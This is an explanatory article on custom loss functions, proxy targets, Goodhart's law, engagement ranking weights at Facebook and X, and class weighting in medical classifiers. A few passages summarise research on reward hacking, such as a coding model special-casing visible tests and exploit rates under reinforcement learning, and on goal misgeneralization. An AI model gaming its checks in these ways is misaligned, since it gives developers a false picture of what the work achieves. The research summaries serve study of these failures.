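# Custom loss functions and multi-objective training: making optimisation serve real-world goals

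## How a goal becomes a loss function

A loss function is a formula that turns a machine-learning model's errors into a single number. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Most projects use a standard loss. A custom loss is one that designers write or alter because the standard formula favours the wrong answers for their purpose. Multi-objective training trains one model for several goals. Both practices exist because a computer can improve only a number that it can compute, and people's goals for a model rarely come in that form.

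### From outcome to trained model

Suppose a meal delivery company wants to quote arrival times that customers can plan around. This is the intended outcome, what the designers want to happen in the world, whether or not anyone can measure it. To train a model, the company needs a target, a recorded quantity for the model to predict. It might choose the minutes between the order and the moment the driver taps "delivered". It also needs a metric, a number for judging the trained model, such as the share of orders that arrive within five minutes of the quoted time. Finally, it needs a loss for training to minimise, perhaps the average squared error in minutes. Part of the intended outcome can be lost at each step between the outcome and the trained model.

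Mistakes in choosing a target to represent the outcome are the hardest to fix later. Delivery drivers, for example, may tap the button that records a delivery while still in the street, several minutes before the customer has the food. Lenders face the same difficulty when they predict whether a borrower will default. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe a Federal Reserve dataset in which "default" covers any borrower who fell 90 days behind on at least one account or had a new collection-agency account. They warn that more data cannot fix a poor target, because it only helps the model predict the flawed quantity more accurately.

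A target can also be measured accurately and still be the wrong quantity to predict. Child-welfare agencies that screen calls want to know how much risk a child faces if nobody intervenes, but their records include children they helped, whose outcomes may be better as a result. The agencies want E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention given the facts of the case X, while a model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under past decisions. Such a model can label children who respond well to help as low-risk. Training only on cases without intervention can fix this if no unrecorded factor affected both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case sometimes went without intervention.

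In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models spot this problem when asked to write the prediction code. Without a hint, none of the six models in their first group handled it in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models handled it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. Prompts that spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure raised the rate to 99–100%. In 57% of the newer models' unprompted child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it.

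Turning a target into a metric reduces many different errors to one number. The five-minute share treats an order that is six minutes late the same as one that is an hour late. It also doesn't directly measure the business result, which is why Google's project-planning guide *Measuring success* separates business metrics, such as revenue, from model metrics. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, another Google guide, Zinkevich advises teams to start by optimising something simple that they can trace to the system's own action, such as whether a user clicked a link. Teams should keep indirect effects, such as whether the user came back the next day, for launch decisions. Zinkevich argues that most metrics rise together early in a project, so the choice matters little until the easy gains are gone. If the optimised metric rises but the team still does not want to launch, Zinkevich advises revising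 the objective.

The last step, training a model to minimise the loss, introduces errors of its own. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) divides them into approximation error (no network of the chosen kind fits well enough), statistical error (the training sample differs from the wider population) and optimisation error (the algorithm does not reach the lowest training loss available).

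### Why a loss must usually be smooth

Most training uses some form of gradient descent. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The algorithm computes it, moves every parameter a small step downhill, and repeats:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Suppose the meal company's model has a single parameter p, the quote it gives for every order, and that four past deliveries took 20, 22, 24 and 54 minutes. The mean squared error has slope 2(p − 30), where 30 is the mean of the four times. At p = 20, the slope is −20, so a step size of 0.1 moves the quote to 22. The next two steps give 23.6 and 24.88, and the quote approaches 30. Large neural networks train by the same rule, with the gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples at each step.

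Under the company's real metric, a quote of 30 minutes fails for all four deliveries because each misses by more than five minutes. A quote of 29 would bring the 24-minute delivery within range, but moving from 30 to 29.9 changes nothing, so the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves the quote at 30. As Hardt and Recht explain, any loss that simply counts errors has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth loss that stands in for a metric or decision that gradients cannot optimise. The surrogate need not be perfectly smooth. Absolute error has a kink where the prediction equals the recorded value, but it trains well enough because it slopes everywhere else.

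### How the loss determines the best answer

Two reasonable losses can disagree about which prediction is best, even with identical data and perfect optimisation. For the four deliveries:

| Quote (minutes) | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Deliveries missed by more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 258 | 9 | 1 |
| 23 | 243 | 9 | 1 |
| 24 | 230 | 9 | 1 |
| 30 | 194 | 12 | 4 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean, 30, where the errors above and below cancel out. Absolute error is lowest anywhere from 22 to 24, and the median is by convention the midpoint, 23. Within that range two deliveries lie on each side, so moving the quote by a minute adds as much error as it removes. If the slow delivery had taken 94 minutes, the mean would rise to 40 and the median would stay at 23. A company budgeting total driver hours needs the mean, while the median is probably more useful to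 a customer deciding when to be home.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a scoring formula can favour the worse-informed forecaster when it doesn't suit the quantity being forecast. In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the median minimises expected absolute error, and in this simulation the median was less than half the mean. Gneiting recommends either announcing the scoring formula in advance or asking for a named quantity, such as the mean, and scoring it with a formula that suits it.

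Uber faced the same conflict with its arrival times. According to *DeeprETA* (2022), Uber's paper on the system, fares depend on the mean error, while food deliveries need a low absolute error and few extreme misses. Uber's engineers started from the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold δ and linear beyond it. On the four deliveries above, δ = 5 gives a best quote of about 23.7 minutes, and any δ of 24 or more gives 30. The engineers also added a setting that penalises late and early errors differently. The new model cut mean absolute error by 7.83% relative to Uber's routing engine, while the previous type of model cut it by 5.07%. The paper's ablations, tests that remove one component at a time, changed parts of the network but not the loss, so they do not measure how much the custom loss contributed.

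A designer who cares about both kinds of error can minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. With a weight of 1 on mean squared error and 10 on mean absolute error, the best quote is 27.5 minutes. The Pareto front is the set of solutions in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. For these two losses, it runs from 24 to 30 minutes. A quote of 23 is not on it, since 24 has the same absolute error and a lower squared error. Changing the weights moves the answer along the front, although in some problems, some points on the front can't be reached with any choice of weights.

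Some models output a probability, such as the chance that an order will be late. Designers usually want these probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the orders given a 20% chance of lateness should be late. But a model can be calibrated and still be useless for identifying which orders will be late. For example, if a fifth of all orders are late, a model that outputs 20% for every order is perfectly calibrated.

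### Rewards in place of losses

Many tasks have no recorded right answer. Nobody can list the correct movement for every position of a robot arm, or the one correct reply to a request for advice. Reinforcement learning handles such tasks with a reward, a numerical score for actions or answers that the model is trained to increase. The model tries an action, a scoring process returns a reward, and training makes the better-scoring actions more probable. The reward can be as abrupt as pass or fail, because training adjusts the model's probabilities, which change smoothly with its parameters. But the reward covers only what the model tried and does not show what would have been better, so training may need a great many attempts.

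According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a language model's rewards may come from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, from another AI system acting as judge, or from an automatic check such as a unit test for code. Even the automatic check measures only part of what developers want. If it looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem, it gives the same reward to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

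### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these rewards, like the driver's tap, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the intended outcome. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for once people start optimising it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Machine learning is unusually exposed to the problem because, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out, training a deep network by definition means optimising a measure.

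Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart:

- Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, a candidate who scores 10 points above average on the measure will on average be only 5 points above average on the goal.
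- Strong selection can push a system into conditions where the old relationship fails, as when wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can measure accurately.
- An intervention can change the measure and leave the goal untouched. A teacher who alters test scores has taught nobody anything.
- Other people can exploit the measure for their own ends. The usual example is the possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

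The harm from optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak, and raising the measure still helps, though by less than it appears to. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores go with worse outcomes and maximising the measure does damage. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to examine the highest-scoring cases closely rather than to reject every proxy.

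Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward in ways its designers did not intend, as when a coding model special-cases the visible tests instead of solving the problem. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all possible policies (rules for choosing actions, including randomised ones), this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but how often a trained model finds the hack has to be measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a tool-use benchmark on which the exploit rate was 0.6% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning. Because this compares only two models from one family, it at most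 suggests that reinforcement learning raises the rate.

### Telling a wrong target from a wrong loss

When a finished model disappoints, the fix depends on whether the fault lies in the records, the loss or the training. If drivers tap the button too early, a model can predict the taps perfectly and customers will still wait at the door. The company then needs different records, not a different formula. If the records are sound but the model predicts 30 minutes for meals that mostly arrive in under 25, the loss is wrong for the purpose. Switching to absolute error fixes that without new data. If the loss is right but training stopped too soon, the company needs more steps or a better optimiser.

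These faults can hide one another. The run that reached 24.88 minutes after three steps had optimised squared error badly, yet its quote was off by more than five minutes for only one delivery. Training it properly raises the quote to 30 minutes, which is off by more than five minutes for all four. An engineer watching the five-minute metric would see the model get worse with more training, and might blame the optimiser for a fault in the loss.

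*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a guide for practitioners, describes the Optimization Verification test. The tester takes an output that people agree is better than the model's own and scores both with the formula that the system optimises. In Ng's translation example, if the better translation also has the better score, the search algorithm failed to find it. Otherwise the scoring is at fault. For the meal company, a quote of 23 suits customers better than 30 but has a higher squared error (243 against 194), so longer training would not have produced it. The test cannot distinguish a wrong loss from a wrong target, since both show up as bad scoring. Telling them apart requires checking what the recorded times represent.

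A correct formula and a low training loss do not guarantee the intended behaviour in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives examples of systems that were trained on a correct specification and performed well in training, but competently pursued an unintended goal in unfamiliar situations. Training scores alone cannot reveal this fault, because pursuing either goal produces the same score until the situation changes.

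## Choosing the outcome that training measures

No loss function can correct a target that records the wrong thing, because a loss only compares the model's predictions with the recorded values. Two hospitals could have identical records, in which one group of patients costs less to treat than another. The cheaper patients might be healthier at the first hospital, but just as ill at the second and struggling to get appointments. Any loss gives the same score to the same predictions at both hospitals, so training produces the same model. If the hospitals use its predictions to find the sickest patients, the second will overlook people who need help.

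For squared error, a line of algebra shows where the fault lies. Let Y be the outcome that the designers care about, M the recorded target on the same scale, and X the facts known about a case. The best possible prediction is

E[M | X] = E[Y | X] + E[M − Y | X]

More data or a better optimiser will not shrink the last term, which is the average recording error for cases like X. The model still ranks people correctly if that error is the same for everyone, but if it differs between groups, the ranking can be wrong however well the model fits. Designers who know how the records are wrong can adjust them, but they have to learn this from some other source.

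### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-known example comes from US programmes that give extra care to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so health systems buy software that ranks patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such algorithm. Tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates at the time.

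The algorithm predicted each patient's health-care costs and did not use race as an input. The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. If the score measured illness equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally sick.

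Black and White patients with the same score were not equally sick. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Patients of both races with the same score went on to cost about the same, so checking only the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed the problem. The error came from using cost as a measure of illness. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on treating them.

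To estimate how many patients the algorithm had passed over, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a working model has to predict, so the researchers also trained new models that differed only in their target. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Even the second target is imperfect, since a patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

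The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's test partly addresses that concern for this product, but it can't show how common the fault is in other products.

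Later research has used the case to examine how designers can detect a bad target, and what they can do if they cannot replace it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method for comparing possible targets before building a full model. The researchers took 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, and labelled each record with three possible targets, which were total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They found that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target.

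*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding inputs to a model trained on a proxy can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Suppose that patients who live far from a clinic spend less on care but are slightly sicker than otherwise similar patients. Adding distance to the model improves its predictions of spending but worsens its ranking of patients by medical need. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. Applying the rule requires some evidence about the true outcome for at least a sample of cases.

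### When the target leaves something out

The health algorithm used one quantity in place of another, but a target can also cause harm by leaving things out, even if it accurately measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete target will eventually leave people worse off.

Their model describes the world as a list of attributes that people value. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The designer gives an optimiser a fixed proxy that includes some attributes and omits at least one. The optimiser then maximises the proxy.

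One of the paper's examples is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and users' limited attention imposes the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers include only A and B in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the optimiser moves each pair in step:

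| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation improves the real outcome at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and giving up a little diversity raises both a lot. These early gains fit Zinkevich's observation that most metrics rise together at the start of a project. After the second row, further trades do more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising, so the optimiser continues until diversity and well-being both reach their minimum.

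The main theorem covers any proxy of this kind, whichever attributes the designer picks. Full optimisation drives total value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the feed example, the floor at zero limits the damage. The theorem also requires that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. If instead each extra unit of revenue always reduced well-being by one unit, and people valued the two equally, the optimiser could keep trading well-being for revenue forever without lowering total value.

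The result does not establish when the harm begins, and a company that stops optimising at the second row has benefited from an incomplete target. The result also depends on the assumption that attributes compete. An omitted attribute that rises with the proxy needs no protection. Designers therefore need to find out which omitted attributes their optimiser is reducing to raise the proxy, and how quickly.

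Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies and a combination of them:

- **Hold the omitted attributes fixed.** Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the optimiser has to avoid affecting a long and partly unknown list of things. In the example it also achieves nothing, because the feed has no spare attention to put into revenue or engagement.
- **Keep revising the proxy.** People can include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and change the list as conditions change. This guarantees improvement if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react.
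- **Do both.** At each step, the proxy includes only the most and the least valuable attributes at the margin, and the rest stay fixed. In the example, a first round trades diversity for revenue until both equal 5, and a second does the same for well-being and engagement quality. The total reaches its maximum of 20.

The second and third remedies assume that people can observe all the attributes and judge what each is worth, but the designers omitted community well-being because it is hard to observe and value.

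### How social media companies score engagement

Social media companies need a proxy because their broad aim can't rank individual posts. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, a platform wants to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal does not determine which post to show a particular person next. Companies therefore predict what the person will do on seeing each post, and combine the predictions:

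score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a model's estimate of the chance that this user takes that action on this post, and each w is a weight that the company sets. The score combines these estimates into one target for the feed, and it works only if the actions are good evidence of what users value.

Facebook's experience with the angry reaction shows how much one weight can matter. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In October 2021 the Washington Post reported, from internal documents, that since 2017 Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook cut the angry face to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, toxicity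 and low-quality news. Facebook set the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020, and its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active.

Outside research helps explain what kinds of posts benefited from the angry reaction. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word about the opposing political side was associated with 67% higher odds of a post being shared, and such words also strongly predicted angry reactions. The study is observational, so it does not establish that the words caused the sharing.

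In August 2026, X, formerly Twitter, publicly released a much larger version of its ranking code, including the weights, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, the system makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Quotes and shares by direct message have weights of about 5, according to Social Media Today. A report to moderators has a weight of −234.

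Suppose X predicts a 10% chance that a user likes a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance that they reply. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. A stranger's provocative post with a 4% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.22. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the stranger's post to 0.165, still ahead of the photo. If X also predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user reports the stranger's post, that would wipe out the post's score.

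Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Some people misread this when the code appeared, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. According to comments in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, so that a rare action can still affect the ranking. Choosing such weights is a separate problem from deciding whether the actions are worth predicting.

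X has already revised its formula because people also reply to posts that anger them. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, told users that angry replies had been causing people to see more of the content that angered them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In July 2026 X gave more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost" and said that it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, a figure that has had no outside check. The published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which quadruples it, and does so only for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. The friend's photo would now score 0.25 and rank first. For a stranger's post, a predicted reply, angry or not, still has ten times the weight of a predicted like.

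### Engagement compared with what users say they want

If engagement were a good proxy for what users value, people would prefer the posts that an engagement algorithm picks for them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which had come from the algorithm, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

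Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, contained more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so which political feed was better depended on whether it was judged by time spent or stated preference.

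The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But nobody used this feed in daily life, and about half the tweets it was chosen from had come from the engagement algorithm. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

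People's actions may also conflict with their broader values, not only with their ratings of single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

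Replies may explain the pattern. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but this was much less true of their replies. Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. The evidence about replies is thin because it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and few of those actions were replies. The data also date from 2024, before X changed how it treats friends' posts.

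Field experiments have had mixed results on whether ranking changes people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues, who replaced the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram with chronological feeds and found no significant effect on hostility between parties. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change, possibly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which remain in their feeds after it is switched off.

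In an experiment on X during the 2024 US election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked people's feeds for ten days, moving posts hostile to the other party up or down. Feelings towards that party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when people saw less hostility. Milli and colleagues note that moving such posts down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. A platform may therefore be able to remove some of what users dislike without reducing engagement much, though ten days is too short to show whether people would eventually visit less.

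### Stated preferences are flawed targets too

Asking people what they want also introduces errors. Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers, because answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with poorer material. Some of their answers reflected views about what other people ought to see. Users might approve of a feed built on such answers but not read it.

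Ranking a feed by stated preferences can also make it more one-sided. In Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. By contrast, Milli and colleagues note, an earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favour their political side deliberately but their racial or religious group more by reflex, in which case asking them to reflect would correct only the racial or religious bias.

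The form of the question also matters. Participants in the young adults' study judged a feed as a whole, weighing its balance and range of views, which ratings of single posts can't capture. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users set the values they wanted their feed to promote. The resulting order didn't correlate with the engagement feed's order, which shows that the two targets differ but not that the new one is better. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein, whose team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds similarly, warned that it could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes.

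Companies also have far less data for predicting survey answers than for predicting clicks, because users click constantly and rarely answer surveys. Many platforms already add predicted survey answers to the ranking score, although engagement still dominates it. A workshop of 18 experts from industry and research agreed that adding these predictions can help to keep users. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings have more direct feedback, but a rating given moments after an answer may also differ from what the user would think later.

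Milli and colleagues also changed their simulated feed so that when a person wanted two tweets equally, the one without political hostility came first. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers chose the goal of reducing hostility themselves, rather than deriving it from clicks or survey answers.

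## Weighting errors by their cost

Even with accurate records, a hospital has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. A model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays can raise a false alarm, which inconveniences a healthy patient, or miss a real case, which may be fatal. A standard loss treats the two mistakes alike. Designers can weight the mistakes by their harm in the loss itself, or they can train with the standard loss and apply the weights when they act on the model's output. In theory both methods lead to the same decisions, but experiments have found differences.

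### The decision threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability q of pneumonia, a false alarm (a false positive) costs c_FP, a missed case (a false negative) costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and sending the patient home has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the treatment threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. Doctors should treat anyone with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia, even though nearly everyone they treat close to that threshold won't have it. The figure of 99 is illustrative, not a medical estimate.

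Costs can also vary from case to case. In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues assume that investigating a suspicious card payment costs 10, whether or not it is fraudulent, and that missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment. An investigation is worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeds 10 divided by the amount. That gives a threshold of 1% for a payment of 1,000 and 20% for a payment of 50.

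### Class weights

To put the same costs into training, designers multiply the loss on each example by a weight that depends on its class. Most classifiers train on log loss, also called cross-entropy, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the correct answer. With y = 1 for pneumonia, y = 0 otherwise, and p for the model's output, the 99:1 version is

loss = −99 × y × log p − (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

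For patients whose true probability is q, the average loss is −99q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope is zero where 99q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so the best output is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.5, and 0.10 becomes about 0.92. The weighted model therefore crosses the usual cut-off of 0.5 where an unweighted model crosses 0.01. The formula also keeps patients in the same order of risk, so in theory weighting during training works as well as weighting afterwards.

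However, the weighted output can no longer be read as a probability. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) trained networks to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays with three sets of weights: equal, 9:1 and 99:1. Only the equal weights gave calibrated outputs. The other weights distorted the outputs by close to the amount that the theory predicts, and reversing the distortion restored calibration. For the 99:1 weights, the corrected probability is q = p / (p + 99(1 − p)), where p is the network's output.

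Many designers choose class weights based on how rare a class is, rather than how harmful it is to miss. *CheXNet* (2017), an influential pneumonia detector, weighted each class by the other's share of the training data. If 1% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, this produces 99:1 weights regardless of how harmful a missed case is. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) criticises advocates of such weights for not explaining why imbalance is a problem in itself. *MultiSense-Pneumo* (2026), a screening system for clinics with few resources, still weights its cough classifier by the ratio of negative to positive cases, and also applies a 3:1 weight in favour of pneumonia. It then treats the output as the probability of pneumonia, although a 3:1 weight alone would turn a true probability of 0.25 into 0.5.

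Adjusting after training makes it easier to change the costs, because a hospital can move the threshold without retraining the model. The hospital can also correct for a change in how common the disease is, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines the two adjustments. Suppose a model is trained on data from a hospital where 1% of patients have pneumonia, then used at one where 10% do. If the disease looks the same on X-rays at both, the odds for every patient rise elevenfold, so an output of 0.01 becomes 0.10 while the cost threshold stays at 0.01.

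### Quantile loss

When a model predicts a quantity instead of a class, the equivalent of class weights is quantile loss, also called pinball loss. It charges different prices for predictions that are too low and too high. For the meal company's arrival times, it could be

loss = a × (minutes late) + b × (minutes early)

where at least one of the two terms is always zero. Quoting one minute more saves a for every order that would have been late and costs b for every order that would have been early. The two balance when a share a / (a + b) of orders arrive by the quoted time, so this fraction plays the same role as the decision threshold. With equal prices the best quote is the median, as with absolute error.

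For the four deliveries of 20, 22, 24 and 54 minutes, the best quote is 24 if a minute late is twice as bad as a minute early, and 54 if it is four times as bad. With thousands of deliveries, the change would be less abrupt, but high-quantile quotes always depend heavily on the slowest orders. Uber's arrival-time loss also treats late and early errors separately, but uses a smoother formula.

### Focal loss

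Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model finds difficult, whatever they cost. Researchers at Facebook introduced it in 2017 for finding objects in photographs, where almost every region that the model examines is empty background. Thousands of easy background regions can contribute more to the total loss than the few regions that contain something. If p_t is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then

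focal loss = −(1 − p_t)^γ × log p_t

With γ = 0, this is ordinary log loss. With γ = 2, a common choice, an example's loss is a hundredth of its usual value when the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and a quarter when it gives 50%.

Focal loss also distorts probabilities, though differently from class weights. Minimising the average loss for each true probability gives these best outputs:

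| True probability | Log loss | Log loss with 99:1 weights | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.69 |

Focal loss pulls every output towards 0.5 but leaves 0.5 itself unchanged. With a cut-off of 0.5, its ideal decisions are therefore the same as those of ordinary log loss, and any benefit must come from what the network learns during training. A designer who also cares about the costs of errors must add class weights or move the cut-off. In the pneumonia example, the cut-off would be 0.15, compared with 0.01 for log loss.

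### Weighting in training compared with adjusting afterwards

The equivalence between weighting and adjusting assumes that both methods learn the same things about the patients. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Misaligned by Design* by training pairs of models that differed only in their loss. They trained one model with class weights and the other on plain log loss. They then multiplied the second model's probability for each class by that class's weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

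The researchers trained a convolutional network to sort 91,324 chest X-rays by condition, and a vision transformer to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with 10 and 100 classes. In most tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of every other. For the photographs, this was the hardest class, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. In another X-ray test, they weighted every condition by its rarity. They trained each version five times.

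They compared the models on two measures. Weighted loss is the formula that the weighted models trained on, applied to test images. Classification utility looks only at the final choice of class, and each correct choice earns that class's weight. The figures are averages over the five runs:

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards | Gain |
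|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 0.292 | 0.309 | 5.82% |
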